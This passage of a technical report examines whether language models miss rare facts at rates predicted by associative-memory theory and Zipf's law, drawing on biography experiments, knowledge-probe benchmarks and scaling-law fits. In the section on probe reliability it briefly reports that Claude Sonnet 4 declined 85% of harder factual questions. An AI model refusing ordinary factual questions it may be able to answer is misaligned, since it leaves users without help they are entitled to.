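Gradient training of the matrix can come close to this ideal. In one simulation, Kim and colleagues trained a matrix for 20 steps with Muon on 100,000 facts with a = 1.5. When the batches were not too large, the number of facts recalled stayed close to the theory's estimate of how many appear in the data at all. The biography models, in contrast, stored only half as much after 100 exposures as after 1,000.

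A simple correction is to require k exposures per fact (own calculation). Training then covers only the facts that come up at least k times, so T in the formula becomes T/k and the error grows by a factor of

k^(1−1/a).

| Zipf exponent a | Increase in data error, k = 100 | Increase in data error, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1.5 | 4.6 times | 10 times |
| 1.1 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |

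In a million draws at a = 2, roughly the 780 most common facts have an expected count of at least one, but only about the 25 most common reach 1,000. Requiring an expected count of 1,000 instead of one therefore raises the data error from 0.07% to more than 2%. Filling a matrix that can hold 1,000 facts then takes about a billion draws instead of a million.

The correction changes the constant in the error law but not its exponent, so on a logarithmic plot the error falls with the amount of data at the same slope for any k. An experiment could therefore confirm the predicted slope even if the assumption of one exposure were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

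No single value of k fits every model. A model with spare capacity can learn the same facts from fewer exposures, as the trade-off between size and training time shows. Step size also matters, since 100 exposures at γ = 0.1 have about the same effect as ten at γ = 1 in the table of storage weights. The rest of the training data can matter even more.

### Training data with many rare facts

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this influence by mixing biographies with low-value text. One-eighth of the training tokens came from biographies of the people they wanted the model to learn about. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared only rarely. The next table gives the capacity ratio for the first group alone, relative to a model trained with 100 exposures and no other text.

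| Training data | Exposures per useful person | Useful capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Useful people only | 100 | Baseline, about 1 bit per parameter |
| Seven-eighths rarely repeated people | 100 | 20 times lower |
| Seven-eighths rarely repeated people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| Seven-eighths rarely repeated people | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| Seven-eighths rarely repeated people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
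| Seven-eighths rarely repeated people, useful text tagged | 100 | 2 times lower |
| Seven-eighths rarely repeated people, useful text tagged | 300 | Same as baseline |
| Seven-eighths from only 1,000 people | 100 | Same as baseline |

The tag is a special token at the start of every useful biography, like a website's name at the start of a page. The model is not told that the tag marks valuable text. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which sources are rich in knowledge and learn more from them.

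The capacity loss must come from the large number of rare facts. In the last row, with 1,000 endlessly repeated people, useful text makes up the same small share of every batch and training takes just as long, but the model loses no capacity.

In an associative memory, the damage would come from interference, which grows with the sum of the squared storage weights. Suppose there are 200,000 useful people with 100 exposures each. The seven-to-one ratio then gives each of the 100 million other people about 1.4 exposures. (Allen-Zhu and Li give 0.2, which seems to leave out the factor of seven.) With weights in proportion to frequency, the sums of squares are

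- 200,000 × 100² = 2 billion for the useful people, and
- 100 million × 1.4² = about 200 million for the others.

The rare facts thus add only about a tenth to the sum, too little to explain a twentyfold loss. The 1,000 repeated people would have about 140,000 exposures each and add nearly 10,000 times the useful sum, but they did no harm in the experiment. Frequency weighting therefore wrongly predicts that the repeated people do more harm than the rare facts.

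Weights that level off do better on this comparison. With the training rule of Cabannes and colleagues at γ = 1 and five answers, interference from the rare people is about 17 times the useful sum, while interference from the repeated people is only 2% of it. The first number depends heavily on the step size, however, and ranges from 0.6 at γ = 0.1 to about 400 at γ = 10. The rule also predicts the wrong effect of longer training. At 1,000 exposures, when each rare person has appeared about 14 times, their interference rises to about 110 times the useful sum, but in the experiment longer training removed most of the loss. Neither kind of weighting explains all the results, so interference alone is not enough to explain them. All calculations in this comparison are this report's own.

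### Competition for limited capacity

A model may also leave facts out because its capacity is better used for other text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mix of invented biographies and ordinary web text. They counted an attribute as memorised only if the model reproduced it exactly.

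Models recalled almost none of the facts until biographies made up a large enough share of the training mix. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 people, recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the tokens, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million people, stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. There was a similar threshold for model size. At a fixed share of biographies, models recalled almost nothing below a certain size and most of the facts above it. The jumps also appeared in the loss on unseen text, so they do not result from the all-or-nothing scoring.

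Much longer training did not remove the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures to each person. It had enough total capacity, since at 55 bits per person, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, 320,000 biographies contain about 18 million bits, or 0.25 bits per parameter (own calculation).

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. A fully trained model uses its limited capacity wherever one more bit lowers the overall loss the most. A simplified version of their argument shows why this produces a threshold (own calculation). Let biographies make up a share r of the tokens, and let there be N people with biographies of L tokens each. A given person then comes up once every NL/r tokens. Storing one more bit about that person lowers the average loss by

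r / (NL) bits per token.

With a share of 20%, 320,000 people and about 100 tokens per biography, using one more bit of capacity for biographies lowers the average loss by six billionths of a bit per token. That bit could instead be used for web text. Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text falls as a power of model size, so the benefit of one more bit there shrinks as the model grows. In a small model, the bit reduces loss more if used for web text, so the model doesn't store the biographies. Once the model is large enough, using the bit for biographies reduces loss more. Because all the people are equally common, their biographies all become worth storing at about the same model size, which explains the sudden jump.

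The argument also predicts that the critical share falls as a power of model size. Gu and colleagues confirmed this for the invented biographies and for a set of real facts from Wikipedia.

The associative memory has the same trade-off. More training data doesn't help the matrix store a fact that is too rare for its width.

However, the knapsack argument doesn't explain the capacity losses in Allen-Zhu and Li's mixtures. With 200,000 useful people, each one appears about 70 times as often as each of the other people, so a fully trained model should store the useful people first. The capacity loss shrank as training continued, which suggests slow learning rather than selective storage. Even so, 1,000 exposures in the mixture gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter, compared with two bits without the other text (own calculation).

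Slow learning may also play a part in the web-text experiments. As the share r fell, the number of steps the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach a given accuracy at first grew in proportion to 1/r. Below a share of about 40% it grew faster, and at 25% it was more than twice the number predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares. At low shares, it is hard to tell whether the model would eventually learn a fact or never learn it.

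Both explanations suggest concentrating the available exposures on fewer tokens or fewer facts. Without raising the share of biographies, Gu and colleagues either trained on a random subset of the people or added compact rewordings of the biographies, so that each fact came up more often in the same number of tokens. Both methods increased the number of biographies that models memorised, for invented people and for real ones from Wikipedia. Leaving out some facts can therefore increase the total a model learns.

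## Whether language models miss rare facts at the predicted rate

Larger language models recall rarer facts, as the theory of associative memory predicts, and existing experiments support the predicted order in which models learn facts. The experiments do not determine the exponent, so it is much less certain that the models' errors fall at the predicted rate.

The theory predicts that a model stores the most common facts first and that the number it can store is proportional to its parameter count P. If queries follow Zipf's law with an exponent a above 1, the share of queries the model misses then falls as P^(−(a−1)). Quadrupling P halves this share at a = 1.5 but reduces it by only about a quarter at a = 1.2. If a matrix with d² weights holds only about d facts, the exponent on P is half as large.

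Allen-Zhu and Li's two-bit experiments cannot test this prediction, because every person appeared equally often in the training data. A model that stores F of N equally common facts misses a share 1 − F/N, which is 90% at a tenth of the size needed to store them all, 50% at half and 10% at nine-tenths (own calculation). On logarithmic axes, this curve is nearly flat and then falls steeply, so it does not resemble a power law even though storage grows steadily.

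### Biographies with unequal frequencies

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*. They generated biographies of 400,000 fictional people in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li, but gave the i-th person a frequency proportional to (i + 1,000)^(−a). They set a to 1.05, 1.2, 1.35 or 1.5, and to zero in a comparison run, which made all frequencies equal. Their models had between 3.4 and 253 million parameters.

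With unequal frequencies, the loss fell towards a constant as a power of model size. The power was larger when a was larger, as predicted. With equal frequencies, the loss stayed nearly flat up to a critical size and then dropped sharply, a threshold much like those Gu and colleagues found.

Pan and colleagues also split the facts into four classes by frequency. Small models reduced the loss only on the most common class, while larger models also reduced it on rarer ones. Each model had a frequency below which its answers became unreliable, even for facts that appeared many times in training. Frequency was not the only influence, since small models learnt a person's major, which has relatively few possible values, before attributes with more.

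These results confirm the order of learning and the direction in which *a* changes the exponent. They only weakly test the value *a* − 1, because the list of people ends at 400,000. The table, calculated here from the frequency formula, shows the share of biographies that are about people a model has not stored, if it has stored only the people who appear most often.

| | Equal frequencies | a = 1.05 | a = 1.2 | a = 1.5 |
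|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people stored | 97.5% | 56% | 45% | 26% |
| 100,000 people stored | 75% | 20% | 14% | 5% |
| Exponent between these two points | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Exponent for an endless list, a − 1 | – | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The error falls faster than the endless-list theory predicts because a model that has stored facts about 100,000 people is approaching the end of the list. Adjusting the fit's constant term can account for this, but the fitted exponent then depends on how well the data determine that constant.

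Some of the rarest facts may also have been missing because the models had too little training on them. The models processed 5.8 billion tokens, or about 170 biographies per person on average if a biography has 85 tokens. At a = 1.2, the most common person appeared roughly 20,000 times and the rarest about 15 times (own calculation), while transformers usually need hundreds of exposures to store a fact efficiently. The biographies contain about 22 million bits by Allen-Zhu and Li's count, which a model with 11 million parameters could hold at two bits per parameter (own calculation). Above that size, improvement probably comes more from faster learning than from additional capacity.

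### The same law from a budget of bits

Pan and colleagues also derive the power law without assuming a matrix. Their idealised model divides C bits among facts, given the facts' true frequencies. They assume that the loss on a fact falls exponentially with the number of bits allocated to it.

The best division of a budget of C bits gives common facts more bits, so that every stored fact contributes equally to the average loss. Facts beyond some rank K get none. For a Zipf law with exponent a, the fact at rank x gets a number of bits proportional to a·ln(K/x), and the total is roughly proportional to aK (own calculation). The number of facts stored is therefore proportional to C, and the loss falls as C^(−(a−1)).

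In this solution, the stored facts are not perfectly known and together contribute a loss of order K × K^(−a), while the facts beyond rank K contribute about K^(−(a−1))/(a−1). Both fall at the same rate, so under these assumptions the power law holds for the loss as well as for the share of facts left out. The result depends only on a fixed budget being used optimally, not on how a transformer stores facts, so confirming the power law would not confirm the Hebbian rule or any other storage method.

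### Facts in the training text of open models

Invented biographies are far more regular than the text that developers train language models on. To study real facts, researchers need both a model and its training text, and few developers publish that text. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's accuracy on factual questions rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer.

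Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, presented at the language-technology conference ACL, extended this approach to 21 public models and three of their own, with between 14 million and 176 billion parameters. They tested the models on 12,671 facts of 15 kinds, such as the location of a company's headquarters, and asked about each fact in 20 different wordings. An earlier version of the study, *SMI* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes the test in detail.

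For every fact, the team searched the training text for documents that contain the subject s, the answer o, or both. With P standing for the share of documents, they calculated

I = P(s,o) × log [P(s,o) / (P(s) P(o))].

The first factor is larger for facts whose subject and answer often appear together. The logarithm compares this frequency with the frequency expected by chance, so a document that names a company's headquarters counts for less if the company appears in many kinds of documents. The team's example is that models should recall NVIDIA's headquarters more easily than Apple's.

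The correction for chance is small for most facts. If subject and answer appear together 100 times as often as chance would predict, rather than ten times, and P(s,o) stays the same, the logarithm doubles. This has the same effect as doubling the number of documents that contain both (own calculation).

The team then took the logarithm of I and rescaled it to a number z between 0 and 1. The final predictor for a model with Φ billion parameters is

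z^(1 + 1/Φ).

In the 2025 version, this predictor explained more than 75% of the variance in accuracy for models above one billion parameters. The ACL abstract says more than 70%. In both versions, it predicted accuracy clearly better than the count of joint documents alone.

This is good evidence that rare facts are harder to recall and that size helps, but it is little evidence about the predicted exponent, because the formula fixes in advance how size affects recall. For a fact with z = 0.5, the predictor is 0.25 at one billion parameters, 0.47 at 10 billion and 0.50 at 100 billion. For a rarer fact with z = 0.2, it is 0.04, 0.17 and 0.20 (own calculation). Beyond about 10 billion parameters, extra size barely changes the predictor, even for rare facts. Jiang and colleagues chose the formula to level off in this way, whereas in the associative-memory theory every doubling of capacity moves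 the cut-off further down the ranking.

The 2025 version also reports a ceiling of about 80% accuracy on these questions, and the ACL abstract describes the evidence as showing an intrinsic limit on what pre-training can achieve. The matrix theory predicts no such limit for facts that are common enough. Other explanations seem at least as likely. A document can mention both a company and a city without stating that the company is headquartered there, and a model can store a fact but answer some of the 20 wordings incorrectly.

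### Obscure questions and parameter counts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* covers a wider range of model sizes, but without access to the training text. Its author, Bojie Li, compiled 1,400 questions on facts such as the founding years of museums and the research fields of computer scientists. He excluded questions whose answers a model could work out instead of remembering.

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six models of increasing strength, which he calls landmarks. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier contains questions that all six landmarks get wrong. A model's overall score is its average over the tiers.

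In the revised version, which leaves out 89 ambiguous questions, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points to the score, and the line explained 91% of the variance. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variance, compared with 41% for the number used per token. This agrees with the finding that different experts hold different facts.

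Larger models improved on different questions from smaller ones. The gain per tenfold increase in model size was 7 percentage points in the easiest tier, 30 in the fourth and 2 in the hardest. Small models had already learnt many of the easiest facts, and hardly any model was large enough to learn the hardest.

A score that rises linearly with the logarithm of model size looks different from an error that falls as a power law, and the choice of questions explains much of the difference. Li argues that the number of facts above a frequency cut-off grows logarithmically, but under Zipf's law the number of facts more common than f grows as a power, f^(−1/a). The score is logarithmic if storage is proportional to model size and the questions are spread evenly over the logarithm of rank (own argument). The benchmark's questions are spread roughly this way, because every tier counts equally and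 the landmarks differ in size by large factors.

The tiers determine most of the slope. Five landmarks are open models with 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and 1,000 billion parameters. By construction, the smallest answers only the first tier and scores about 1/7, and each larger model scores about 1/7 more, up to 5/7. A line through these five points rises by 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, close to the measured 15.9 (own calculation).

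The other 88 models weren't used in the sorting, so their closeness to the line is a real result. Models from different developers learn obscure facts in a broadly similar order, and larger models learn more of them. But the Zipf exponent can't be inferred from the slope, because the slope depends on the choice of landmarks.

Recovering the exponent would require knowing how often each fact appears in training and weighting the questions accordingly, but the study has only indirect measures of frequency. On average, models recognised 7% of researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. For 78 other questions, recall correlated with the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page (correlation 0.77).

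A subject's fame is also a poor proxy for how often a particular fact about it appears in text. Models answered questions about names and founding years almost equally well for obscure entities (30% and 26% correct), but did much better on names for prominent ones (73% and 47%). A text that mentions a famous bridge will usually name it, but few such texts give the year it opened.

### How reliable the knowledge probes are

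The first version of the study had more serious problems. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran its code and found that the code replaced negative tier scores with zero, although the paper said it did not. That version deducted points for wrong answers, so the replacement favoured small models, which guess more often. Without the replacement, the share of variance explained fell from 92% to about 82%. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9%) as ambiguous or wrong.

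Correcting both problems lowered the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from about 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC consider neither number reliable. Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, without outside review. He added that the method could not yet determine the size of closed models.

The revised version no longer deducts points for wrong answers. Its size estimates have a margin of about a factor of three in either direction, which leaves out some sources of error. Not counting variants of the same models, only two of the open models used for the fit have a trillion parameters or more. The scoring also treats a refusal as not knowing the answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while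 the older model declined 15%. An error rate measured this way includes facts that a model may know but does not state.

The broad trend among open models does not depend on these disputed estimates. Sturb and LawrenceC concluded that the basic idea was sound and that several of the original findings still held when they checked them.

### One exponent for both data and parameters

Another way to test the theory is to compare how performance depends on data with how it depends on size. Both exponents come from the same Zipf law, so one determines the other. With limited data, the error falls as T^(−b), where T is the number of draws and b = 1 − 1/a. Solving for a gives

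a = 1/(1 − b), and therefore a − 1 = b/(1 − b).

If the number of facts stored is proportional to P, the parameter exponent should be b/(1 − b). If only about d facts fit into d² weights, the exponent should be half that. Requiring many exposures per fact does not change b, so this test does not depend on one of the theory's weakest assumptions. The theory of Pan and colleagues gives the same relation, with a data exponent of 1 − 1/a and a capacity exponent of a − 1.

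The best-known measurements of both exponents come from work on Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted their loss with a constant plus two terms, one falling as a power of the parameter count and the other as a power of the number of training tokens. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the data from a published figure and obtained a different fit. The table shows the test results for both fits (own calculation).

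| Fit | Data exponent b | Implied a | Predicted parameter exponent, facts proportional to P | Predicted parameter exponent, about d facts | Fitted parameter exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.37 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The original fit is close to the prediction for storage proportional to P. The reanalysis is far from that prediction and much closer to the one for storage of about d facts. The parameter exponent hardly changed between the two fits, so the difference comes almost entirely from the data exponent, b. In the formula, an increase of 0.09 in b raises the predicted parameter exponent by 0.19, so the test can rule out a storage law only if the fit determines b precisely.

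Even a precise match would not show that language models miss rare facts at the predicted rate, because loss is not the error rate. Average loss covers every token, including those that depend on grammar, style or reasoning. Pan and colleagues show how this could distort the data exponent. In their theory, the loss from unlearned grammar falls as 1/T, while the loss from missing facts falls more slowly, as T^(−(1−1/a)). A single power law fitted to the sum over a limited range will have an exponent between the two.

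Missing facts also add different amounts to the loss. Not knowing a birth date adds many more bits than not knowing a gender, yet each counts as one error. If rare facts typically have more possible answers than common ones, the loss falls more slowly than the error rate (own argument). A model can also keep lowering its loss on an answer it already gets right by becoming more confident in it.

The values of a in the table are well above the word-frequency exponents that Enoch and Dohmatob measured, and those exponents are too low to produce such a power law. If the Zipf explanation of the loss is right, the relevant items are probably not individual words. They might be facts or something else.

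### Skills learnt in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues proposed such an alternative in 2023. As Enoch and Dohmatob summarise it, overall performance can improve smoothly because a model learns many separate skills, and text requires some of them far more often than others. A skill might be closing a bracket, continuing a numbered list or adding two numbers.

Suppose that how often skills are needed follows Zipf's law, that every skill takes the same number of parameters and training examples, and that the model learns the most commonly needed skills first. Then the parameter exponent is a − 1 and the data exponent is 1 − 1/a, the same as for facts (own argument).

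The derivation uses only the frequencies of the items, the order in which the model learns them, and the assumption that each takes up the same amount of capacity. The consistency test therefore gives the same result for skills as for facts, and a power law in the total loss cannot show whether a model is learning facts or skills.

Skills differ from facts in that a model can apply a skill to cases it has not seen. Nam and colleagues (2024), whom Enoch and Dohmatob also discuss, studied a task built from many parity problems. In each problem, the model has to say whether the number of ones among a few particular digits is odd. Once it has learnt the rule, it can answer for combinations of digits that never appeared in training. There is no such rule for working out the birth date of a fictional person whose biography the model has not seen.

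Incomplete training can also produce the same curve. Enoch and Dohmatob report that Kunstner and Bach (2025) found that a simple next-word model trained by gradient descent improves with the number of steps at the rate 1 − 1/a. The model's table has room for every pair of words, so its errors come from slow learning of rare items, not from a lack of capacity.

Tracking models over time is one way to separate facts from skills. Some researchers have found that the capability of open models per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, a trend known as the Densing Law. If this trend held for obscure facts, scores on the knowledge probes would rise by 1.3 percentage points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* finds a rise of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from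 zero.

Sturb and LawrenceC found a similarly flat trend in the first version's data, including when they compared only models from the same developer or the same model family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require more reasoning, models of a given size gained about two points a month. Part of that gain may come from training aimed at such benchmarks. Still, for a given number of parameters, better training seems to have improved models' abilities much more than their recall of obscure facts. The total loss combines both, so its exponent may not measure fact storage.
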